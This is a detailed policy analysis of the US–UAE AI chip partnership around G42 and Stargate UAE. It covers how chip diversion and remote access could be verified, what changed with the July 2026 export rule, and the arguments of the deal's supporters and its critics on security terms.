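1. The official's computer sends each chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back. A correct signature shows that this particular chip is switched on and connected, provided that nobody has extracted the key.
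2. A trusted computer near the campus repeats the exchange and measures how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. That rules out China, which is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi. It does not distinguish the campus from a warehouse in Dubai.
3. The chip signs a report on its basic software. The official compares it with an approved version to see whether anyone has tampered with the software that produces the records.
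4. For each job, the system creates a signed record of the customer account, the chips, the time and the number of tokens. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If G42 later deleted or altered an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match.
5. The official compares the registered chips with Nvidia's shipping records, and the recorded work with the electricity use. If the meters show a cluster at full load while the records account for half its capacity, somebody is running jobs outside the system.

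These steps would provide strong evidence against diversion. A smuggled chip would stop responding, or respond too slowly, and the official would know its serial number. A broken chip would also stop responding, so someone would still have to visit the site to check whether it was there.

Remote access is harder to check. The records can prove that an account used 5,000 chips for three weeks, but not who is behind the account. If a Chinese company rents the chips through a front company in Singapore that has passed G42's checks, every signature will be correct. Token counts also reveal little about what the tokens were for, because a model for designing drones and a model for translating contracts can use the same number. To learn more, the official would need to see the customer's data or model, which commercial customers would resist.

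The official would still have to take some things on trust. The records are only as complete as the software that creates them, which G42 would normally install and maintain. An official who receives summaries from G42 has much weaker evidence than one who can query the chips directly, and G42 has promised only "structured engagement channels" with regulators. The system also might not detect someone copying model weights, because a file can be copied from storage without involving the chips.

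At Stargate UAE, G42 reportedly owns the chips, but OpenAI is to run the models, so OpenAI's software would process the tokens. Tracking them would therefore require OpenAI to share its records or let G42 install monitoring tools in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI might reasonably refuse the monitoring tools, since they could be used to spy on its models.

### A published model: the validated end-user programme

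BIS has written public rules for a similar situation. Its data centre validated end-user programme lets vetted operators receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the most detailed version, which dates from January 2025. That version was part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and Chavez found no report of a validated end user at either the Microsoft–G42 sites or Stargate UAE. The January 2025 version shows what BIS once considered reasonable in return for easier access.

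| | Validated end users (January 2025) | Approved entities in the UAE (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | BIS approves the chips' owner and, if different, the operator | BIS approves the ultimate consignee and all end users |
| Sites | BIS lists the address of each data centre | No list of sites |
| New data centres | Company notifies BIS 180 days before chips go there | No notice |
| Security | Company certifies that it meets a published baseline | No published baseline |
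| Amount | Limits by company and country | No published limit |

The security baseline is the most important difference. It consists of paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the regulations, and was to take effect in January 2026. BIS also planned to require it of any facility that stored the most advanced closed model weights under a new licence exception for close allies, so the same written standard would have covered both chips and weights. G42's system may be as good or better, but the public cannot compare the two because G42's is described in press releases rather than a legal text.

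A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could also place at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that group, such as the UAE. To put one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, a company would have needed about 14 GW worldwide (1 ÷ 0.07). This figure is approximate because BIS measured processing power, not electricity.

The new licence exception would have imposed duties even on buyers in close allies. A Japanese buyer using it would have had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before renting the chips to companies from outside this group of allies for training the largest models. The July 2026 rule does not require G42 to certify this.

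The old programme's written requirements were stricter in nearly every respect, but it was not designed for continuous monitoring. If the common operating picture works as G42 describes, officials would learn far more about daily use from it than from a notice 180 days before delivery. A good set of conditions would combine a written baseline that BIS can enforce with technical evidence that the operator is meeting it.

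### Whether the duties survived the July 2026 rule

Supplement No. 8, the list of approved entities, does not require recipients to secure a cluster, report on its use or admit inspectors. New chips for G42 therefore arrive without any published security conditions.

Whether licence conditions still apply to the chips G42 received earlier under licence depends on section 750.7(i) of the regulations. It provides that exporters, and foreign buyers who accepted licence conditions, "are no longer bound by these conditions" once the items can be exported without a licence. Nvidia has been able to send GB300 servers to G42 without a licence since 10 July 2026. On this reading, the conditions on G42's earlier chips ended that day. So would those on Microsoft's chips, since Microsoft is also an approved entity.

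The paragraph's test seems to be whether a particular export would need a licence today, because it also ends conditions when items become eligible for a licence exception, and exceptions often depend on who receives the goods and why. One could argue instead that the "items" have not become licence-free, since the same servers still need a licence for most buyers in the UAE and BIS has only exempted certain recipients, but this reading is weaker. BIS has not publicly applied the paragraph to G42, and neither Covington nor Morgan Lewis discusses it in their notes on the July rule.

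If the conditions ended, these chips would still be subject to the export regulations, so G42 would need a licence to transfer them to an unapproved Emirati company. BIS could also still punish a breach that occurred before July.

The older chips are a small part of the total. G42's November 2025 authorisation covered at most 35,000 chips, and Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached the company before the rule changed. At 2 kW a chip, Stargate UAE's full gigawatt could power 500,000. Even if all the conditions on the 35,000 chips survived, they would apply to only 7% of that number.

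In August, Just Security reached the same conclusion about the effect of the rule, though it did not cite section 750.7(i). It wrote that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that the limits on Chinese remote access had ended with the licences. It also found no new Emirati security commitments. In November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS began requiring licences for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

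The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology as a reason for easing the controls. It reports that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments, including matching investments in American data centres. It does not say whether the UAE also reaffirmed its security commitments, and it does not mention any duties for G42's clusters.

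Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 may well keep its controls, since it has already paid for them and American customers will expect them. But a company can relax a voluntary control without breaking the law or having to tell BIS.

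Several other documents might still bind G42. The unpublished framework of May 2025 could contain security duties, and in April 2026 the State Department tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law. Those are commitments between governments, which BIS could not necessarily enforce against a company. G42 could also have signed a side letter with the Commerce Department, but neither has disclosed one. The agreement with Microsoft is more likely to still bind G42, because a contract does not end when an export licence becomes unnecessary, unless its unpublished text provides for that.

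The following table shows where each duty stands.

| Source of the duty | Who must comply | Who checks | Binding or voluntary | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | The exporter, and G42 or Microsoft where a condition is directed at them | BIS | Binding, but for approved entities probably only until 10 July 2026 | No |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Microsoft and G42 | Their joint committee, with arbitration in London | Binding contract | Outline only |
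| Regulated Technology Environment | G42 and, according to the ambassador, other approved Emirati buyers | Auditors and both governments, according to the ambassador | Probably binding through licences until July 2026, unclear since | Outline only |
| Common operating picture | G42 | Undisclosed | Voluntary | Outline only |
| May 2025 framework | The two governments | The two governments | Political commitment of unknown legal force | In part |
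| Validated end-user programme | Companies that join (none reported at the G42 sites) | BIS | Binding on members | Yes |
| Part 744 and General Prohibition 10 | Anyone who deals in the chips | BIS | Binding | Yes |

The last row includes the restrictions on Chinese companies and on military uses, which BIS expressly preserved in July. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, move, service or otherwise deal with an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Morgan Lewis points out that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation, so a supplier cannot ignore strong signs of diversion.

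These rules forbid certain conduct but do not require G42 to produce the evidence that would reveal it. Exporters have some reason to ask for that evidence themselves, since Covington advises them to investigate before shipping if they have reason to know that a buyer will train models for Chinese companies. Nvidia could demand assurances from G42 in its sales contracts, although neither company has published any such assurances.

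Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region. These systems could also matter again for G42, which will have to apply to keep its status if it has not become an American company by the time its approval lapses in April 2027. BIS could then require the Regulated Technology Environment and the common operating picture as conditions of renewal, or let the approval lapse and attach conditions to new licences. Section 750.7(i) does not provide for reviving old conditions, so BIS would have to negotiate separately for any duties on the chips G42 had received in the meantime.

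## The case that the terms protect American technology

Supporters of the partnership point to who runs the machines, how hard the machines are to move, what the UAE would lose by cheating, and where it would turn if Washington refused. They rarely rely on the written duties, most of which are secret and some of which may have ended in July 2026. The most prominent supporter is David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who helped lead the negotiations. He wrote in May 2025 that diversion to China is "easily addressed with a security agreement and a 'trust but verify' approach", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

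### American companies run the machines

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that Washington would authorise an advanced data centre in the UAE only if it worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. The National reports that his examples were all American: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. Sacks went further, promising that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute", according to the think tank CEPA.

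Supporters argue that if American companies operate most of the chips, their staff can see which customers use them. Those companies also answer to American courts, wherever the chips are. An Oracle manager who knowingly let a Chinese military laboratory onto the cluster would risk prosecution in the United States, and Oracle would risk losing its government contracts. US law would therefore constrain how the chips in Abu Dhabi are used without the UAE having to enforce it. Unlike most of the supporters' other arguments, this one covers remote access as well as diversion. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, call the fear of diversion overplayed for this reason. They expected the chips to be divided as in the reported quota, with a fifth going to G42.

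The case depends on the American share of the campus. G42 reportedly owns Stargate UAE, which is already a fifth of the campus, so American companies would have to own every chip in the other four gigawatts to keep to the expected split. The July 2026 rule doesn't require that. Supporters can reply that who operates the chips matters more than who owns them, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. That is a fair reply for Stargate UAE, but not for the chips that Core42 runs in its own cloud.

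### Racks are easy to count

Sacks's second argument, which he has made more often than any other, is that diversion would be easy to detect. In May 2025 he said that to check for it, one need only "send someone to a data center and count the server racks", according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. A month later he said the racks were eight feet tall and weighed two tons (Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that nobody was going to put one on a forklift, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

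The rack counts support Sacks's argument on this point. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 1,400 racks, and the full gigawatt about 7,000. Two inspectors could count the racks in the first phase in a day, which is far easier than tracing loose chips through a chain of dealers. A large theft from a site with so few buildings would also be hard to hide from anyone allowed inside.

Inspectors would have to be allowed inside to count the chips, but no published text gives American officials a right to inspect. Patel and colleagues support the deal but call physical inspections key, because a person with access to a chip can falsify the location its software reports. They want these inspections to be unannounced. Counting chips can't detect remote access, so they also propose identity checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power. They admit that such checks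 can fail, as when Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained most of the silicon for its own AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary.

### Cheating would cost the UAE its supply

The UAE has based a national strategy on chips it cannot make. *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, an article in Lawfare, notes that only the United States can currently provide them at scale. They also age quickly, so the UAE will need new ones every few years. Washington would cut off the supply if it found out that the UAE had helped China.

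A simple inequality expresses the reasoning. Cheating is a bad bet for the UAE if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that Washington discovers the breach and acts on it, L is what the UAE would lose, and G is what it would gain. Suppose, for illustration, that losing American supply would cost the UAE $30 billion, and that the chance of discovery and punishment is only 10%. China would then have to offer something worth more than $3 billion. Few favours to a Chinese company are worth that much.

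L is probably large, since nearly all the chips the UAE wants are still to come. The value of p is more doubtful, because it depends on both Washington's ability to detect a breach and its willingness to punish a military partner and major investor. Sacks showed little doubt that the UAE would comply when he said in July 2025, "I know that our Gulf state partners will honour our security agreement" (Combs (2025), in *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*).

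The inequality also applies only to a decision by the state. A technician who takes a bribe, or a front company that deceives G42, does not bear the national loss and so has no reason to weigh it.

### The nuclear precedent

Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba presents the safeguards as a continuation of long-standing practice. "This is nothing new", he wrote in May 2025, citing the UAE's use of American weapons and its civilian nuclear programme. The programme rests on a 2009 agreement with the United States, in which the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its own soil. Either process can produce material for a bomb. Nuclear policy specialists call those terms the "gold standard", and the ambassador used the same phrase for the AI partnership when Washington authorised chips for G42 (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department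 Authorization*).

This argument infers the UAE's future conduct from its past conduct. The UAE accepted stricter limits on nuclear technology than most countries would, has since built a nuclear power plant under those limits, and now has a reputation to protect. This record is evidence that Abu Dhabi will give up some freedom of action in exchange for American technology and abide by the terms.

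The chip terms differ from the nuclear agreement in ways that weaken the comparison. The nuclear agreement is a public text, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, an independent body, inspects the sites. The chip terms have no full public text and no named inspector. Customers abroad can also use a chip remotely, which is not possible with nuclear fuel.

The two agreements also differ in what the UAE gave up. In 2009 it renounced making its own nuclear fuel. The closest counterpart for AI would be a promise not to make advanced chips. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, the UAE instead asked in 2025 for American support for a TSMC factory in the Emirates, and Sacks told Emirati officials he was open to the idea. The May 2025 accord did not include the factory, but no published text rules one out.

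The UAE Embassy adds two more precedents. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing, has a good record of producing classified chips for the US military, but the embassy says it does that work in the United States, in New York and Vermont. Abu Dhabi's airport is a more useful precedent because American customs officers carry out inspections and enforce US law there, on Emirati soil. A permanent BIS office at the campus would be a similar arrangement, and would supply the inspectors required for Sacks's rack-counting argument to work.

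Two American officials have offered newer evidence of the UAE's good faith. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said at the February 2026 House hearing where he praised G42's monitoring plan that the UAE "has worked to address" American concerns about particular transactions with China, Combs reported, but he gave no examples. A month later, during the war with Iran, Sacks said that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China. That is weak evidence, because Iran had reasons to attack an American partner whoever its cloud customers were, and would be unlikely to know about a Chinese tenant hidden behind a front company.

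### If Washington refused, the Gulf would turn to Huawei

Sacks made this argument in June 2025, saying that denying chips to the Gulf would "push them into the arms of China" and that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost" (Alper). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had warned that February that the Biden administration's chip rule would help China spread its AI technology as it had spread its 5G equipment (Combs). Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise warns in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025) against turning away partners who have already shown that they prefer American technology.

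The argument holds only if the UAE would build a campus with or without American chips, Huawei could supply the chips instead, and customers tend to stay with their first supplier. The first and third conditions are plausible, but Huawei could not supply a campus of this size.

Bloomberg (2025) reported that in July 2025 Huawei was offering possible customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand an older chip, the Ascend 910B, in the low thousands. Huawei had no better chips to spare for export, and instead offered remote access to a more advanced system in China. The Emirati organisations it approached showed no interest.

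Huawei has since raised its output, but not nearly enough. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. On paper, Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300 systems, is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, at the low-precision arithmetic that AI models often use. Matching the planned Nvidia chips would therefore take:

- for the first 200 MW, 100,000 × 6.75 = 675,000 Ascend 950s
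- for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, 500,000 × 6.75 ≈ 3.4 million
- for the five-gigawatt campus, 2.5 million × 6.75 ≈ 17 million

The first phase would take nearly half of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. At that rate of production, Stargate UAE would take more than two years of output, and the full campus more than eleven. Huawei does better when chips are compared by memory speed, which often limits how fast a model can answer. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory has half the B300's memory speed, so a million of them would match Stargate UAE's gigawatt of B300s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of that version in 2026.

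China also wants Huawei's Ascend chips, so every one sent to Abu Dhabi would leave one fewer for a Chinese company. A senior Trump administration official put Chinese demand in 2025 at more than a million processors, Bloomberg reported. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even on assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, projects that Huawei's total computing power will shrink relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

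Patel and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025 that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its AI chips outside China, but they praised the deal for securing the Gulf before that changed. This version of the argument is more convincing because it requires only that Huawei become a serious exporter one day. Smaller cloud services are a different market from gigawatt campuses, and Huawei's cloud data centres in Riyadh gave Gulf customers a ready alternative when American providers faced extra reviews, according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication. China was still seeking a larger role in Egypt's AI sector in September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026).

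If the danger is several years away, however, Washington had time to bargain. Bloomberg found that officials disagreed about what Huawei's tiny offers meant. Those who favoured the Gulf projects wanted to move quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers. Others thought Nvidia's dominance allowed the United States to hold out for stronger security conditions.

The Huawei argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from dependence. If Huawei could replace Nvidia, the UAE would have little reason to fear losing American supply, but if it could not, an American refusal would have left the UAE with no campus rather than a Chinese one. Supporters can hold both views only if they believe that the UAE depends on American supply now and that Huawei will become a rival later. In that case, the threat of a cut-off will weaken as Huawei improves.

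### Emirati money and electricity

The last argument is about America's lead in AI more than the safety of any particular chip. American companies want more data centres than they can quickly power and pay for. The Gulf has spare energy and capital, and the UAE has promised matching investment in American data centres. The partnership should therefore increase the computing power available to American companies in both countries. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, calls the region an "external accelerator". OpenAI makes a narrower version of the claim, based on the UAE's planned investment in Stargate sites in the United States.

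The UAE has delivered some of the promised investment. At a June 2026 event in Washington with executives from Core42 and MGX, speakers said that the UAE and its partners had committed to build 5.7 GW of computing capacity in the United States, slightly more than the campus will have. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* also reports more than $100 billion of Emirati investment in the United States over the previous year and describes the UAE as ahead of schedule. Investing $1.4 trillion evenly over ten years would take $140 billion a year, so the schedule presumably starts slowly.

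Soliman's case depends on energy, rather than chips, being the main limit on AI. If chips are scarcer, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for American data centres. The reported quota of 500,000 a year would be about 8% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Chips OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi would still serve an American company, so the loss would come mainly from those G42 keeps for Emirati customers. The evidence on scarcity is mixed. Even at the June event, speakers said a shortage of memory chips was increasingly holding back construction. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* also disputes the energy premise, arguing that the American bottleneck is largely due to permits and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have plenty of power.

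### Where supporters disagree

The largest disagreement is about G42. Lutnick's list of approved operators named only American companies, but six months later his department authorised chips for G42. Helberg treats G42's voluntary monitoring as a possible model for other large companies. NDTV reported that other administration officials remained wary of G42's commitment to American priorities and wanted legally binding provisions before anyone announced a deal.

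If only American companies received chips, the case that the terms protect American technology could rest largely on US law and American staff. Once G42 receives them too, the case depends much more on the UAE's incentives and record. In July 2026, Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 said that the company had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft, and that the UAE's new export status would not loosen them (商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026)).

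Supporters also differ on how firmly the UAE has sided with the United States over China. "We are not hedging", the ambassador says on the UAE Embassy's website. Soliman concedes that the Gulf states could still pursue their AI plans through Beijing, though that route would be longer and more complicated. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute, another Washington think tank, told The National that the UAE had reserved its highest tier of technology partnerships for American companies, while Chinese companies remained interested in the region. His description fits the evidence better than the ambassador's, and it is enough for the supporters' case because the terms need only keep these chips from China, even if Chinese companies still do business in the UAE.

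Outside supporters generally ask for more safeguards than Sacks does. In January 2026, Soliman welcomed G42's authorisation in a memo for the Middle East Institute, but urged the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements so that every partner would meet the same standard. Chavez thinks the Gulf partnerships could become prototypes for others if the two sides implement them well. Patel and colleagues have the most detailed list. Besides inspections and customer checks, it includes attempts by American-led teams to break into the systems, background checks on staff, and limits on how fast data can leave the storage that holds model weights. No official text published so far requires any of these.

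## The case that the terms are too weak

Some critics of the partnership oppose putting computing power on this scale in the UAE under any terms. Others would accept the campus on stricter terms, including many of the safeguards on Patel and colleagues' list. Unlike supporters, this second group thinks Washington should have withheld the chips until it secured those safeguards.

### Who holds which view

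Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who served in the Trump and Biden administrations, raised both kinds of objection to the July 2026 rule on the day it came out. He warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China", according to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. Better safeguards might prevent that. But his main objection was that the sales would worsen an "already extreme supply shortage" of AI chips in the United States. Safeguards wouldn't ease the shortage, because chips sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American data centres.

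John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has moved from one side of this debate towards the other. In January 2025 he and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed barring advanced American chips from any country that hosts a Chinese military base or regularly hosts Chinese forces, according to Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025). That rule might well have excluded the UAE. China's air force announced in December 2025 that it would attend joint training there, as Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers* reports, and the two countries had held exercises before.

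By June 2025, however, Moolenaar was praising the UAE deal. He wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that it could strengthen American dominance if it came with "appropriate guardrails" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He made eight recommendations, and refusing to host Chinese bases was now one of the conditions for partners.

Democrats used harsher language but mostly asked for conditions too. Two days before the campus announcement, Krishnamoorthi voiced concern that China could obtain the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). A group of Senate Democrats called the Gulf agreements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, The Cipher Brief reported, but their letter asked for scrutiny and guardrails rather than cancellation. After the July 2026 rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on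 Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to explain the decision to the Senate Banking Committee.

### Keeping leading computing power under American jurisdiction

Opponents of the campus regard computing power as a strategic asset. Dangerous new AI capabilities are most likely to appear first on the largest clusters, and Washington has the most authority over clusters on US soil. The United States leads in building the largest clusters, but the UAE has the money and energy to catch up. On this view, Washington would give away part of its lead even if no chip ever reached China.

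Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepts most of these premises. It counts the UAE among the "nondemocratic states with the potential to compete" with American leadership in computing, but recommends continuing the partnership as long as the largest clusters stay in the United States and its closest allies.

Whether the campus would threaten that lead depends on its size. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) offer thresholds measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older H100 chip. They consider tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 in two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres large enough for leading models.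 More than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

They count one GB200, the predecessor of the GB300, as about 2.5 H100s. Applying that ratio to the planned chips gives:

- G42's November 2025 authorisation: 35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100-equivalents
- the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE: 100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000
- the full gigawatt: 500,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million

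The 2025 authorisation was therefore far below the 400,000 mark, but Stargate UAE would pass it when about a third full. The comparison is rough because the thresholds date from May 2025 and the largest clusters keep growing. The American company xAI was already planning a site with a million GB200s, twice as many chips as Stargate UAE could hold.

Egan cites estimates that training a leading model could take 5 to 8 GW by 2030. Stargate UAE, at one gigawatt, would be too small for that, but the whole campus would just reach the lower figure. The argument about America's lead therefore applies less strongly to Stargate UAE than to the other four gigawatts. Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted by The National (2025), said the five-gigawatt plan was bigger than all other major AI infrastructure announcements up to then.

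Supporters reply that American companies lack electricity at home, so chips they don't use abroad would sit idle. Egan gives them some support, noting that new data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. But Just Security estimates that before the war with Iran, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months on average in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. If a typical project saves only two months, speed is a poor reason to build abroad.

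If American companies do need foreign electricity, they could build in countries that are closer allies. Egan suggests Australia, which already runs Pine Gap, a top-secret desert base established by a 1966 treaty, jointly with the United States. A remote AI site there could follow American security standards. But Australia would still have to supply steady power on the scale of the UAE campus, which is already under construction.

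### A promise cannot replace possession

The second argument is that the UAE would physically hold the chips, so it could use them in ways its commitments forbid if it changed its mind. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that once chips leave the country, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon". She added that current allies could later become competitors. Chavez warns that without clear legal arrangements, the host country's sovereignty over the buildings could override American influence, whatever the two sides originally intended.

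Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who advocate stricter terms, offer the best reply. They call the threat of refusing future licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. They also point out that a state could not easily seize separate data centres and combine them to train one huge model, which is a reason to divide the chips among several companies.

Cutting off chip supplies would work slowly, however. If a cluster replaces a quarter of its chips each year, it would still have three-quarters of its computing power a year after Washington stopped supplies, and half after two years. A government that wanted the chips for one urgent project could finish it in that time. The threat of a cutoff would do more to deter a gradual betrayal, because the UAE would also lose the new chips it needs for expansion.

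The July 2026 rule made the threat harder to use. Under the old system, BIS could refuse the next licence. It now has to change the list of approved entities or, in G42's case, let the approval lapse in April 2027.

### Each concession weakens the next negotiation

Washington can demand the most before it grants access, because afterward it can only threaten to take that access away, which would hurt American sellers and anger a partner. The history of chip sales to the UAE fits this argument fairly well.

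With each round of access to American technology since 2024, the UAE has received more and made fewer known security commitments. In 2024, under pressure from the Biden administration, G42 removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments in return for better access, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department imposed security and reporting conditions on 35,000 chips. Just Security writes that the department had reportedly also pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges first. In July 2026 G42 gained the right to buy as many chips as it likes, but Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's ties with China or Russia.

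In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that Washington probably had more leverage then than it would for years to come. In an August 2026 Just Security article with Andrew Leber, they concluded that the administration had "handed away" control over computing power.

Other governments can cite the UAE's terms as a precedent. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the same status. Just Security expects both to ask for it. Washington would find it hard to demand more from Israel, a closer military partner, than it asked of the UAE.

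Supporters see the upgrade as a reward for the UAE's investments and its help against Iran, one that encourages other countries to align with Washington. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, told Bloomberg that it was good policy to keep "those who support our values" within the American technology ecosystem. He has a commercial interest in the policy because G42 has sought to buy chips from his company. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the earlier sales as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

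This reply shows that the United States gained something, but not that the gains make the chips safer. Military help against Iran is valuable, but it doesn't help BIS find out who is renting G42's servers. Washington does keep one important source of leverage, since it can set new conditions when G42's approval comes up for renewal.

Chavez adds that dependence can run in both directions. Gulf money helps finance American AI companies, which might then avoid disputes with their investors over governance or human rights. That money could also influence US export decisions.

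### What stricter terms would contain

Advocates of stricter terms believe the UAE would have accepted them. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the Biden administration's similar assumption that governments would "jump through procedural hoops" for superior American technology. Egan argues that complying with American requirements is probably still the UAE's most practical option because China cannot yet supply the Gulf. She expects that to change as China's industry grows, which makes early bargaining more important.

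Chavez wants transparent rules for which countries get access and on what terms. Where a country's legal system can't support credible oversight, he would require direct contractual control, monitoring while the systems run, and limited exposure to the most advanced AI. Egan proposes using the security requirements of the abandoned Biden rule as a baseline. In April 2026, the State Department tied chip access to security compliance, Bloomberg Government reported, but outsiders cannot see what the UAE must demonstrate.

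In his letter, Moolenaar objects to limits on the number of chips because chips keep improving. If the next generation were twice as fast, the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would allow twice as much computing power without any renegotiation. The Biden rule would have limited computing power instead, letting a foreign company that met its security standards buy the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, or about 128,000 GB200s.

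Chavez worries about what he calls drift, in which a company licensed for 100,000 chips adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each step could comply with the rules, but together they could produce a site that no American official had assessed as a whole. For G42, the July rule removed even the limited check that a licence requirement provides.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer joint ventures with American companies, or their subsidiaries, to giving a Gulf company sole control of many chips. An American company would answer to the US government, they argue, although they concede that cloud providers see little of what their customers do. G42 disagrees that sole control would be unsafe. Its spokesperson told Semafor in October 2025 that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely.

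**Inspection and reporting.** Moolenaar's letter asks for chips that report which city or state they are in, and for tamper-evident cameras in data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want regular reports to Washington and cooperation with American investigators. Adamson, who visited a data centre in the UAE, found its controls robust in many ways but said the Commerce Department must have the capacity to check them. Supporters can point to G42's voluntary monitoring plan, but critics want the company to be legally required to provide the same information.

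**Limits on leading models.** Moolenaar's letter makes the most far-reaching demand, that all training of leading models take place in the United States and that their weights stay "physically and legally under U.S. control". A model's weights have to be loaded onto the chips that run it, so the demand, taken literally, would stop OpenAI from running its best models in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could use the site only for weaker models, which would remove much of the reason for a gigawatt cluster of the newest chips.

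The letter is inconsistent on this point, because it also proposes that no country without a US defence treaty should host more than 10% of the computing power used to train leading models worldwide. Under the stricter demand, the UAE's share would be zero, at least for American models. The 10% limit would not affect Stargate UAE if OpenAI used it only to run finished models. Egan's position is easier to apply. Under it, the United States and its closest allies would keep the most powerful clusters, and other partners would receive less computing power under strong security standards.

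### Which demands Washington adopted

The table compares the main demands with what is publicly known in December 2026. The unpublished framework might contain more.

| Demand | Who asks for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published security conditions | Chavez, Soliman | Not adopted |
| A limit on computing power | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, House Select Committee on China | 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025, no limit in the July 2026 rule |
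| American operators | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Planned for Stargate UAE, but G42 can run chips in its own cloud |
| Inspection and location reports | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, House Select Committee on China | No published duty; G42 is piloting voluntary monitoring |
| Leading models trained only in the US or its closest allies | Egan, House Select Committee on China (US only) | Not adopted |
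| Limits on Chinese customers' remote access | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, House Select Committee on China | Partly adopted in BIS's worldwide rule of November 2026 |
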